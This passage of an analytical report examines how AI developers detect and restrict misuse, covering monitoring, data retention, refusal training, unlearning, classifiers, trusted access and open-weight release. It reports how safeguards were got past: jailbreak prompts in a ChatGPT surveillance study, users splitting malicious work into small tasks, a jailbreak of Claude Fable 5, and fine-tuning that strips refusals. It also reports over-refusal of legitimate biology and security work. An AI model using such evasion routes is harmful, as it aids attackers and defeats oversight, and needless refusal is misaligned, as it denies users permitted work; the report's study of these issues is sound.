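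Ranking users by their number of flags is even worse, because a company would end up investigating virologists and heavy users first. At the 1 percent false alarm rate, a harmless user who sends 1,000 requests will get about ten flags, while someone who asks one dangerous question and leaves will get at most one.

Investigators have few simple ways to spot misuse. Among the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, skill and the number of techniques only weakly predicted risk, and whether people used a chat window or a coding agent did not help predict it.

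### Requests that look ordinary

Capable offenders know that AI companies are watching. Anthropic argues that an openly stated harmful purpose is often a sign that the user isn't very sophisticated, and that more careful users keep "plausible deniability" by asking only for things that have a believable innocent explanation. A classifier that detects stated intent will therefore tend to catch the least capable offenders.

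It is reasonable to suspect that an innocent-looking request may hide misuse. But if an obviously malicious request is evidence of guilt and an innocent-looking one is evidence of skilful concealment, no request could ever clear anyone. Anthropic avoids this problem by also considering who is asking, on whose behalf, and what else they have asked for. In the chikungunya case, for example, the link to a military research institute helped prompt a fuller investigation.

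The Russian procurement case shows how much context can matter. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes, compare prices and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. The goods included German-made magnetic sensors, several thousand solar wafers for spacecraft, oxygen systems for aircrew, and encryption equipment. The person had also won a contract to build a hospital for a Russian National Guard unit. Purchasing clerks everywhere write such messages every day, and Anthropic describes each request as seemingly "individually mundane".

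The requests looked very different when read together. The user claimed that the sensors were for civilian biomedical work, but emails to suppliers disguised who would receive the goods. Briefings in Russian, which Claude helped to write for the user's director, openly described the arrangements as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic would have had a much weaker case without those briefings, and even with them it couldn't confirm whether some of the final customers had links to the Russian government or defence industry.

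The manager was caught partly because it was convenient to use an AI system for all their office work, and anyone who does that will eventually paste in a candid memo as well as polite letters. Users in other cases were just as careless. One person compiling files on religious leaders disclosed that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state, and a local security bureau wrote a manual on how to use Claude for its daily reports on dissidents. Such disclosures help companies detect misuse, but they could become less common as more people learn that companies are reading what they write.

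People can also spread a project over several sessions, accounts or providers, so that nobody sees all of it. In one Iranian malware case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into smaller tasks. Anthropic found that the weapons developers also split up their work. A reviewer who sees only one piece may correctly judge it harmless, so solving this problem requires showing reviewers more of the pieces rather than training them better.

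### Testing ChatGPT on surveillance tasks

Surveillance requests are especially hard to judge by content. A facial recognition camera network might protect an airport or track protesters, and the technical questions are much the same for both. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested how ChatGPT handles such requests, using its free public website between March and May 2026.

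The study used 110 prompts in seven categories, such as planning camera networks, writing monitoring software and identifying individuals. Half asked for help in plain language, and the rest were jailbreaks, meaning prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards. One person read every response and judged whether it gave substantial help.

ChatGPT gave substantial help on 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks, or 73 of 110 overall. When Hussain repeated the 22 unsuccessful plain requests with a standard jailbreak phrase in front, eight succeeded. ChatGPT helped least often with disinformation and censorship (8 of 18 requests) and most often with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12), although the latter were arguably the most dangerous.

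Some responses refused a request and then helped with at least part of the task. When asked about suppressing protests, ChatGPT declined to help identify or suppress dissidents, then described how a surveillance system would find the organisers and predict where demonstrations might start. In four other responses, it refused and then supplied working code for a narrower version of the task. Hussain ran these four through two automated graders that researchers often use to measure harmful answers. One classed all four as harmless, and the other gave them low scores. A company that treats a refusal as proof that its safeguards worked would miss such cases.

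The study doesn't show how often ChatGPT would help with surveillance in general. Hussain developed the prompts by trial and error against ChatGPT itself, and some of them described work that a security company might legitimately do. OpenAI's website didn't show exactly which version of the model was answering. Two other AI models agreed with the human judgments between 84.5 and 95.5 percent of the time, which supports the scoring but not the choice of prompts. Refusals that came with code were rare.

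The study also didn't compare ChatGPT with a web search, so it can't show that ChatGPT helps more than a search would. Hussain accepts that much of the information is already in manuals and forums, but argues that the added risk comes from ChatGPT gathering, adapting and explaining it in one conversation. That seems plausible for a small police force with few engineers, but less so for a large intelligence agency.

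Anthropic's cases fit the pattern fairly well. The company banned 16 accounts belonging to two units linked to Iranian security agencies, and one unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. In both the study and Anthropic's cases, technical wording seems to have made requests look more innocent than they were.

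### How long to keep the records

Connecting requests over time requires storing them. Many businesses use AI under zero data retention, meaning the provider deletes each request and answer after processing it. Automated checks can still examine each exchange, but they can't compare it with the same customer's earlier requests. The platform in the chikungunya case used such a service to hide its content.

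Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then deleting it isn't enough. Anthropic therefore began keeping business customers' data for 30 days when it launched Fable 5. Customers generally accepted the reasoning, but many said they couldn't use the models on those terms. Banks and law firms, for example, work under strict rules about who may see inside information or privileged legal documents, and a drug company may have to keep safety reports confidential.

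OpenAI saw an opening in Anthropic's data retention requirement and, on August 19, previewed what it calls Private Safety Processing. Axios contrasted the two companies' policies that day in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement two weeks later, after businesses complained. The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

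Both systems search for patterns across many exchanges without requiring the AI company's staff to read them, but they differ in who acts on a warning. Anthropic's system sends its flags to the customer, whose employees investigate. OpenAI sees the category and severity of an alert and uses them to decide whether to act, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer sees the full alert and can choose to share the content, for instance to support an appeal.

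Anthropic's arrangement makes good sense for a bank worried about a stolen key or a dishonest employee. It makes much less sense if the customer is the offender, because the warning goes to the organisation it is about. How well the arrangement works therefore depends heavily on which customers qualify.

In April OpenAI stressed the importance of human reviewers, but in August it proposed a system in which its staff can't read flagged content unless the customer shares it. OpenAI can still act on a flag, but without most of the context. A vaccine maker and a weapons programme could trigger flags with the same category and severity, and either might refuse to hand over its files. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that the privacy claim was also hard to check because OpenAI hadn't yet released the technical details. As the one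 exception to its privacy promise, OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report.

### Scientists under suspicion

Researchers have reasons to dislike monitoring, since their requests may contain unpublished results, patentable ideas or patient data. Anthropic observes that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" to its models, and that AI companies can therefore learn about threats unknown to governments. This may reassure a biosecurity official, but it could also lead an honest scientist to run an open-weight model on the laboratory's own computers, where no provider can monitor its use. Overly intrusive monitoring could drive both honest scientists and careful offenders away from monitored models.

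David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, takes a more favourable view of monitoring. In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, he argues that dual-use research should continue with safeguards and monitoring. He finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the misuse it described. But a company can describe only the misuse it has found, so these cases are weak support for his view that the risks remain manageable.

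A false accusation could do lasting damage. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists in its five biology cases because identifying them or their laboratories could put them in danger. A scientist who loses an account can appeal, but one reported to a government as a possible weapons developer may never find out. Weak evidence may therefore be enough to refuse one request, but a company should have much stronger evidence before it reports someone. Companies would have to guess less if they checked people's identity and purpose before giving them access.

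### Sharing warnings between companies

No provider sees everything, so companies can learn a lot from one another. Anthropic told other AI developers about the dating apps because the studio had also used their models, and gave Apple and Google details that could help them recognise the apps in their stores. It also warned affected AI companies and government authorities about the chikungunya platform.

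Some of this sharing is easy to defend because companies can pass on a new kind of jailbreak, or a web address that delivers malware, without accusing anyone in particular. In July 2026 Anthropic invited other developers to join a shared framework on jailbreaks. Miami Herald (2026) noted that this could give Anthropic lasting influence over how the industry measures safety. That is a fair concern, but hardly a reason for companies to withhold attack methods from each other.

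Warnings about people are riskier to share because mistakes would spread with them. Anthropic later reversed 42,000 of its bans. If every large provider had automatically copied those bans, each one could have shut someone out of most leading AI systems at once and forced them to appeal to each company separately.

A safer approach would be to treat another company's warning as part of an account's history. In the earlier example, a flag on an account linked to a banned group had about an even chance of being right. That is enough to justify having a person review the account, but not to ban it. Some evidence will still be missing however many companies cooperate. For example, no AI provider has the records of the separate model that the Chinese air-defence researcher ran on an internal network.

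## What developers can restrict, and the cost to legitimate users

Monitoring only works on requests that people have already sent, so developers also limit what a model knows, what it will do and who can use it. In GovAI's August 2026 survey, Isabella Duan and colleagues group current safeguards against extreme misuse into five practices. Developers filter the data a model learns from and adjust its behaviour in post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Before release, they test the model to help decide how to release it and which safeguards it needs. Once people are using it, they monitor requests and control access. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), an industry account, described the state of these safeguards as "nascent".

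The tools differ a lot in cost. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that changing a model's original training data means training it again, which only organisations with a lot of computing power and expertise can do. Controls on a running model are cheap and easy to change. The paper mainly warns that censors could also use all these tools, and the method used to filter out virology would work just as well on political history.

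### Removing dangerous material from training data

Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of a language model's training, uses an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Before training starts, a developer can use software to find and delete dangerous material, such as papers on making a virus more harmful, so that the model never learns what it contained. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, explains that a model without bomb-making knowledge is unlikely to be much help in making a bomb, even if it never refuses.

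For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text, and tested their knowledge of biological threats. The researchers then acted as attackers and tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects from the filtering.

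A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. A user can restore some of what the filter removed by pasting in the missing paper or connecting the model to a search engine that finds it. Leading commercial models are also much larger than the ones in this study, and a larger model might work out some missing facts from harmless material on related subjects.

Filtering training data is hard to get right because the developer learns of a mistake only after training a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments with training data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. According to EleutherAI, some developers reported filtering for safety, but none described their methods, how much data they removed or what difference it made. China's AI safety framework proposes excluding sensitive data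 on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training data, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

The main drawback of filtering training data is that it applies to every user, so removing detailed virology also takes it away from vaccine researchers. More precise filters reduce this loss. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, reports that filtering individual tokens works better than deleting whole documents, so a model could learn from most of a paper without its most dangerous passages. A developer could also train a second model on the unfiltered data and offer it only to registered biologists, but would have to pay for and guard that model too.

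For software, even a precise filter has little to aim at, because maintainers and attackers learn to find flaws from the same text.

### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model and changes how it responds. The developer writes a policy, collects or generates example requests with suitable answers or refusals, and trains the model on them. This is cheaper than filtering and lets the model answer a toxicologist's question about a poison while refusing someone who wants to poison a person. But the model has to tell the two apart by the wording of the request, which the user controls.

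Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) report in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that they gave three leading models two requests for the same actions, which involved collecting stored login details and deleting the records of what had happened. The requests differed only in their introductions, yet all three models refused one and carried out the other.

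Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, think developers rely too much on stated purposes and banned topics. They propose judging the technical content of each request on five dimensions. In their example, two users ask how to make a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a network device. Attackers do this to keep access after a restart, and administrators do it for ordinary reasons. MITRE's catalogue of attack methods puts both requests in the same category, but the five dimensions separate them.

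| Dimension | What it measures | Windows computer | Network device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would complete | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | The harm to expect if the user is an attacker | Low | Medium |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer supplies | One to three years' experience | Ten years or more |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible | Negligible |
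| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users ask for this | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

A company can build policies of different strictness from these ratings. The strictest one in the paper allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. That policy would refuse even the Windows question, because starting a program automatically does little for security, though legitimate users ask it quite often. Much ordinary computing has no defensive benefit, so a company that adopted this rule would annoy many harmless customers.

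The framework is a clear improvement on banning topics, but Linder and colleagues illustrate it with examples and don't measure how much misuse it would prevent. Experts rated the requests by hand and sometimes disagreed. The framework also rates each request separately, so an attacker can still split a project into pieces that each look minor. Ignoring stated intent makes sense when a user claims to be innocent, since anyone can write that, but a developer could reasonably count an admission of a crime against the user.

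### Making a model forget

Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning. They usually prepare a forget set of harmful text and a retain set of text the model should still know. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so the model becomes less likely to produce that text, and trains it as usual on the retain set. Another method, representation misdirection, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes harmful text and tries to keep its activity on other text unchanged.

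Most tests of unlearning check whether a model has lost one set of facts and kept an unrelated set. This is a poor test for dual-use knowledge, because the same concept has both harmful and legitimate uses. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,583 pairs, each with a harmful and a legitimate use of the same concept. The pairs cover 68 concepts, such as encryption, social engineering and robotics. Kale and Harris trained four models on both halves of the pairs, applied four unlearning methods, and had another AI model score the answers from 0 to 1 for harm and for helpfulness. They call the helpfulness score minus the harm score "contextual separation". It is high if a model still helps with legitimate uses but not with harmful ones.

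Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four models, had typical scores. For comparison, Kale and Harris also trained one version only on the legitimate examples and another to refuse the harmful requests.

| Version of the model | Harm | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both uses, before unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| After gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| After representation misdirection | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
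| Trained to refuse harmful requests | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained only on legitimate uses | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent removed most of the harm by making the model nearly useless on the subject. Representation misdirection preserved much more of the model's helpfulness, but its harm score was four times that of the version that had never seen the harmful examples. The refusing version did better than any unlearning method, but its helpfulness on legitimate questions was 28 percent lower than that of the version trained only on legitimate uses. Kale and Harris attribute this partly to unnecessary refusals.

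No unlearning method reliably separated the uses of every concept. Robotics and surveillance were among the three worst-separated concepts for all four methods in the smallest model, as was automation in the Llama model. Within one family of models, separation after representation misdirection rose from 0.26 in the smallest to 0.53 in the largest. But before unlearning, the largest already scored 0.38 and the smallest 0.22, so about half of the improvement probably came from starting with a better model.

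The benchmark leaves out the most catastrophic subjects, such as bioterrorism, where developers would most want unlearning to work. Its harmful answers came from an old model and its legitimate ones from a newer model, so the tested models may have learned to distinguish writing styles as well as purposes. Kale and Harris cite earlier work in which fine-tuning largely undid representation misdirection, which suggests that the method hides knowledge more than it deletes it.

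### Blocking by classifier

No kind of training fully separates good uses from bad ones, so developers add safeguard classifiers, which they can update without retraining the main model. Running a second language model on every exchange takes a lot of compute. Developers can use less by running a probe, a small detector that checks the main model's internal activity for signs of a harmful request. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now run a probe first and use a more compute-intensive check only where needed.

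In June 2026, Anthropic had to strengthen a classifier quickly after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that got Claude Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write an exploit. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the researchers' report prompted the US export controls that took the company's two strongest models offline. The government lifted the controls after 19 days, and Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases.

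Even with a 99 percent block rate, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once, if each attempt were independent. But a hundred blocked attempts would also attract attention, and Anthropic says that anything that got through wouldn't be detailed enough to help an attacker. The company admitted that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

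Public measurements of wrongly blocked work are rough. At the June launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average. These interruptions are not spread evenly. If a tenth of sessions concerned biology or security and all the interruptions happened there, up to half of those sessions would be affected.

After Anthropic changed its biology safeguards in August, Fable 5 switched to a weaker model about 85 percent less often in testing. Questions about interpreting laboratory results and understanding symptoms were among those that went through more often. Removing so many blocks suggests that the company thought most of them had been stopping legitimate work. For the next version, Anthropic reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but it kept a wide safety margin and expected to keep blocking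 some harmless uses. None of these figures gives the share of blocked requests that were legitimate, which would be more useful to a biologist deciding whether to rely on the model.

When classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 in the subjects where the classifiers trigger. A security engineer who pays for Fable 5 therefore often gets responses from the older model.

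### When blocking is worthwhile

Whether a developer should block a request depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the request is harmful, H the harm done if the developer serves a harmful request, and B the benefit of serving a legitimate one. Serving the request has an expected harm of pH. Blocking it has an expected loss of (1−p)B, because the request is legitimate with probability 1−p. Blocking is worthwhile when

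pH > (1−p)B, or equivalently H/B > (1−p)/p.

In the earlier example of a classifier looking for rare misuse, a flagged request from an unknown user had roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. At that probability (p = 0.001), blocking is worthwhile only if H is more than 999 times B. If the developer has checked the user's identity and purpose, and this makes harm a hundred times less likely (p = 0.00001), H must be more than 99,999 times B. The table applies both thresholds to three requests with invented ratios of harm to benefit.

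| Request | H/B | Unknown user | Verified user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with debugging a login page | 100 | Serve | Serve |
| A working exploit for a software flaw | 10,000 | Block | Serve |
| Detailed help with a mass-casualty weapon | 100,000,000 | Block | Block |

This is the basic argument for applying different rules to different users. A single rule for exploits would either deprive security testers of a useful tool or give it to everyone. The calculation also supports refusing some requests from everyone, because no realistic check lowers p enough to justify fulfilling them.

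The result for the exploit depends on how good the check is. If verification makes harm only ten times less likely, the threshold is 9,999, just below the ratio of 10,000, and the developer should block the request. Verified users may also do more damage with an answer, since they tend to be more skilled. If that made H ten times as large, the ratio would be 100,000, and even the better check wouldn't quite justify answering the request.

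H should include only the marginal harm of the answer, and B only what a legitimate user can't easily get elsewhere.

Sending a request to a weaker model can be justified at a lower level of potential harm than refusing it. Suppose the weaker model gives a legitimate user 80 percent of the benefit and an attacker 20 percent of the harmful help. Switching then prevents 0.8pH of expected harm and loses 0.2(1−p)B of expected benefit, so at p = 0.001 it is worthwhile once H is about 250 times B. Refusing outright would require H to be about four times larger. This advantage depends on the weaker model being less useful to attackers, which varies by task, and the groups in Anthropic's threat report accomplished a lot with models weaker than Fable.

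Nobody knows p, H or B precisely, and the harm from a rare disaster is especially hard to estimate. The formula is still useful because a developer who applies it has to count the legitimate work that a restriction would prevent. Like Linder and colleagues' framework, though, it treats each request as a separate decision.

### Trusted access in cybersecurity and biology

Trusted access applies this reasoning by lowering p before the request arrives. Linder and colleagues suggest several levels, from simple registration to full identity checks like those banks make, with more permissive rules at each higher level. Companies mostly use the same model, or a closely related one, for all levels and change the safeguards. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for instance, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations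 have to apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

In cybersecurity, the three largest American developers have all built such programmes. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) compares them. OpenAI's Daybreak has two levels, Daybreak Blue for defensive tasks such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, and Daybreak Red for simulated attacks. Google's Fairwind programme gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber restrictions. Anthropic offers Mythos through Project Glasswing and a separate verification programme.

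OpenAI goes furthest in building models specially for approved users, training its Cyber models to be better at security work and to refuse less of it. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* covered one of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, in August. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November, initially to only a small group of Daybreak Red customers. Researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. These results are good evidence that defenders gain from unrestricted models, but they also show how much damage one dishonest customer could do.

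Access to biology models depends more on belonging to an organisation. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove who they are, which organisation they represent and that the research fits its mission. The organisation must confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders, and a named person who oversees how staff use the programme. It must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. Anthropic also has a verification programme for the life sciences, but its conditions may differ.

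The stricter demands in biology make some sense. A good security researcher may work alone at home, whereas most people who legitimately need detailed virology work for an employer with a laboratory and safety staff. But an employer's approval doesn't prove good intentions. The people in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists, some at state-supported institutions that might have given that approval willingly. An identity check would have confirmed their jobs but not the purpose of their research, which is harder to judge. The insider controls are meant for a different case, in which the institution is honest but one employee isn't.

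Criminals also have reason to steal vetted accounts. The criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model failed, but an approved customer's login might have been easier to steal.

### Who gets left out

Vetting has a large fixed cost, which gives big institutions an advantage. Suppose an application takes $20,000 of staff time, including new procedures and legal advice. That is $20 per researcher at a drug company with 1,000 researchers, but $5,000 per researcher at a laboratory with four. OpenAI's biology terms also require customers to cover certain costs if they use the programme in breach of its terms and others bring claims as a result. A small laboratory may find that risk harder to accept than the paperwork, even if its research is no more dangerous than a large company's.

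Access can also depend on a user's location. When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology and drug discovery, it offered the model only to qualified business customers in the United States. *OpenAI is launching a specialized AI model for drug discovery* (Tolomia, 2026) names Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute among the organisations using it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes supplying NATO's core institutions, which have used up to 300 billion tokens a month. A hospital in a poor country outside such alliances may run the same vulnerable software as these institutions but have fewer people to patch it.

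Developers have widened access for some legitimate users. Through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI has been opening early tests of its Astra model to more organisations and individual security researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI also pays for selected governments and developers to use GPT-Rosalind for pandemic preparedness, including work on early warning systems and vaccines. These programmes help with the price, but applicants still need an American company to select them.

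Developers can reasonably defend starting with large institutions. A flaw in a widely used operating system also affects small hospitals, and the system's maker can protect millions of users with one patch. In biology, a company can check a well-known university more easily than an unfamiliar one. But ease of checking is a poor measure of trustworthiness. If developers keep using it, researchers at lesser-known institutions will get the weaker model for years, for reasons that have little to do with p or H.

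### Withholding a model

A developer can also withhold a model from the public altogether, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. About 150 organisations received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a more capable model, with added safeguards. Withholding the preview gave defenders a head start and Anthropic time to build its classifiers.

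OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar case for a "defender's window", a period in which defenders can use advanced AI before it is widely available to attackers. The argument is strongest for software, because a patched flaw stays patched. The benefit is less obvious for biology, since a few extra months may not be enough to develop a vaccine or build a laboratory network.

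Withholding a model prevents misuse by the public more reliably than any classifier, but it also denies the public all the model's harmless uses. If a model were dangerous only in cybersecurity, translators and accountants would still have to wait for it. Because a general-purpose AI system has so many harmless uses, companies usually prefer to release a restricted version as soon as they can.

Companies have mostly made these choices themselves. Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* asks whether they should, and quotes the Democratic congressman Mark DeSaulnier's view that the federal government "has a role to play". A company knows its own model best, but it also profits from deciding which customers get the strongest version, and people without access have no obvious way to challenge that decision.

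### Why the tools weaken for open-weight models

Most of these restrictions depend on the developer running the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the classifier, and no provider sees the requests or checks the user's identity. The downloaded model includes its refusal training, but *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* explains that the unsafe knowledge is still in the parameters and that a bad actor can easily remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Unlearning has a similar weakness.

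Data filtering resists fine-tuning best because it leaves less hazardous knowledge in the model to recover. For this reason, the University of Oxford (2025) presented the *Deep Ignorance* study as a major advance, particularly for open-weight models. A determined user can still supply the missing knowledge through documents or much longer training.

Open-weight models can also gain capabilities from closed ones. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes research in which fine-tuning open-weight models on harmless answers from safeguarded leading models closed up to 71 percent of the gap in harmful capability. These answers contained nothing for the closed models' classifiers to block. The 71 percent figure is a maximum, but the result means that developers can't fully keep a skill from spreading to other models by blocking its dangerous uses.

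How long restrictions on closed models can delay misuse therefore depends partly on how far open models lag behind them. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) estimated the gap from general benchmark scores. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity alone, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, put the gap at six to seven months.

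The estimates measure different things, so they don't conflict. A model can catch up on general benchmarks and remain weaker at a particular dangerous task. In Anthropic's simulated drone tests, for example, the open-weight Kimi K3 was far behind Claude Opus 5 at hitting a moving vehicle. Raschka's comparison also leaves out unreleased closed models, so the gap with the strongest models is probably larger. On either estimate, a skill that developers restrict today is likely to be available without restrictions within a year.

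### The arguments about releasing them

Open-weight models have real benefits. O'Brien and colleagues, who study how to make these models safer, stress that most researchers could not afford to train such models themselves. Access to the parameters lets researchers improve a model and find and repair its flaws. A hospital or law firm can run one without sending private records to another company. Open-weight models also help people whom trusted access tends to leave out, including small laboratories and researchers in countries that American companies don't serve. And unlike the foreign users of Claude who were cut off in June, people who have already saved a copy of an open-weight model can't lose it because a government switches it off.

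The same independence is the main argument against releasing a model's parameters. A company that hosts its model can apply the formula to each user separately, answering the exploit request for a verified tester and blocking it for an unknown user. A company that publishes the parameters has to choose one rule for everyone and can't change it later, so if it finds that it underestimated H, it can only withhold its next model.

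Supporters of openness often argue that a new release adds little risk if a similar model is already available. This can be true of a single release, but if every developer argues this way, small increases in risk can add up unnoticed, which is the "boiling frog" problem again. The argument is also much weaker for a model that would be the first downloadable one of its kind.

The best compromise is to publish general-purpose models whose training data leaves out narrow, highly dangerous knowledge. For biology, this could preserve most of the benefits of openness, since few users need details of how to make a virus more dangerous, and those who do could apply for access to a hosted model. It would do much less to prevent computer attacks, because a model that programs well can generally find software flaws. For these attacks, restricting closed models mainly gives defenders a few more months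 to patch systems, and the benefit depends on how many they patch.

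## Limits set by law, materials and defence

A developer that restricts its own models can't make its competitors do the same. Small and medium-sized AI companies told Boulanin and colleagues that they seldom made dual use a high priority and lacked the means that the largest developers have to deal with it. Governments can set minimum standards for all developers. They can also act much later in a harmful project, when someone orders DNA, buys a sensor, flies a drone or tries to log in to a water plant. These later controls work the same way whichever AI system, if any, the person used.

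### One system, many authorities

Legislators wrote most safety laws for one product or sector at a time. A company that sprays crops with drones and also sells the drones abroad might use a single AI system to write flight software, protect its office network, program a loading robot and study a microbe that kills pests. At least five bodies of law could apply, often enforced by different officials.

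| Area of law | What brings it into play | What officials examine | What they rarely see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Running an essential service or selling connected products | Security measures and incident reports | What an attacker asked a model to write |
| Biosecurity | Handling dangerous organisms | The laboratory, its staff and its permits | Designs on a computer before anyone orders materials |
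| Machinery | Selling or operating a robot | Guards, force limits and emergency stops | Control code that the owner adds later |
| Aviation | Flying outdoors | The aircraft, the pilot and the flight | What else the software could do |
| Arms export | Sending listed goods, software or technical data abroad | The item, the buyer and the destination | A chat in which a model writes similar code |

All five officials could do their jobs properly without learning that the company had also asked the AI system how to make a drone follow a person. Anthropic probably saw more of the Russian drone swarm project than any Western authority, because the freelancers used Claude for so many parts of it.

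Arms-export law covers some software, so code that guides a missile can be a controlled item. But the law assumes that exporters know what they are sending and to whom. A company whose model answers millions of requests often knows neither, and it is unclear how far the law makes the company responsible for code the model writes.

International talks have a similar gap. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the negotiations behind the UN's Global Digital Compact largely left out the weaponisation of civilian AI because military uses were beyond their scope. The main talks on autonomous weapons have concentrated on AI that armies develop. As a result, a civilian chatbot that helps with a guided rocket is outside the focus of both.

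The Federation of American Scientists recommends that governments hire more technical staff, coordinate across these subjects and learn to check claims about AI without relying entirely on the companies. This seems better than giving all the work to one new agency. An aviation inspector knows far more about drones than an AI office would, and mainly needs someone to call about cases that involve more than drones.

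### What the EU requires of the largest models

The EU's AI Act is the most developed attempt to regulate general-purpose models themselves. Since August 2025, companies that put such a model on the EU market have had to document how it works, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements.

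The EU AI Act adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm across the EU. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses this risk. A common estimate of a model's training operations is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens it trained on. For Llama-3.1-405B, which Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the same text would use about one-thirteenth of the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which matters because small models can gain considerable capability from training on the answers of large ones.

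A company with a systemic-risk model has to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks found. The company also has to report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties also apply to open-weight models.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to ten days for a death. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

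The code's four named risks do not include conventional weapons. Signatories are also supposed to look for other systemic risks, so a developer could add guided rockets or attack drones, but it has more discretion over whether to do so than it has over the four named risks. The code therefore puts biological and computer misuse first, as developers already do.

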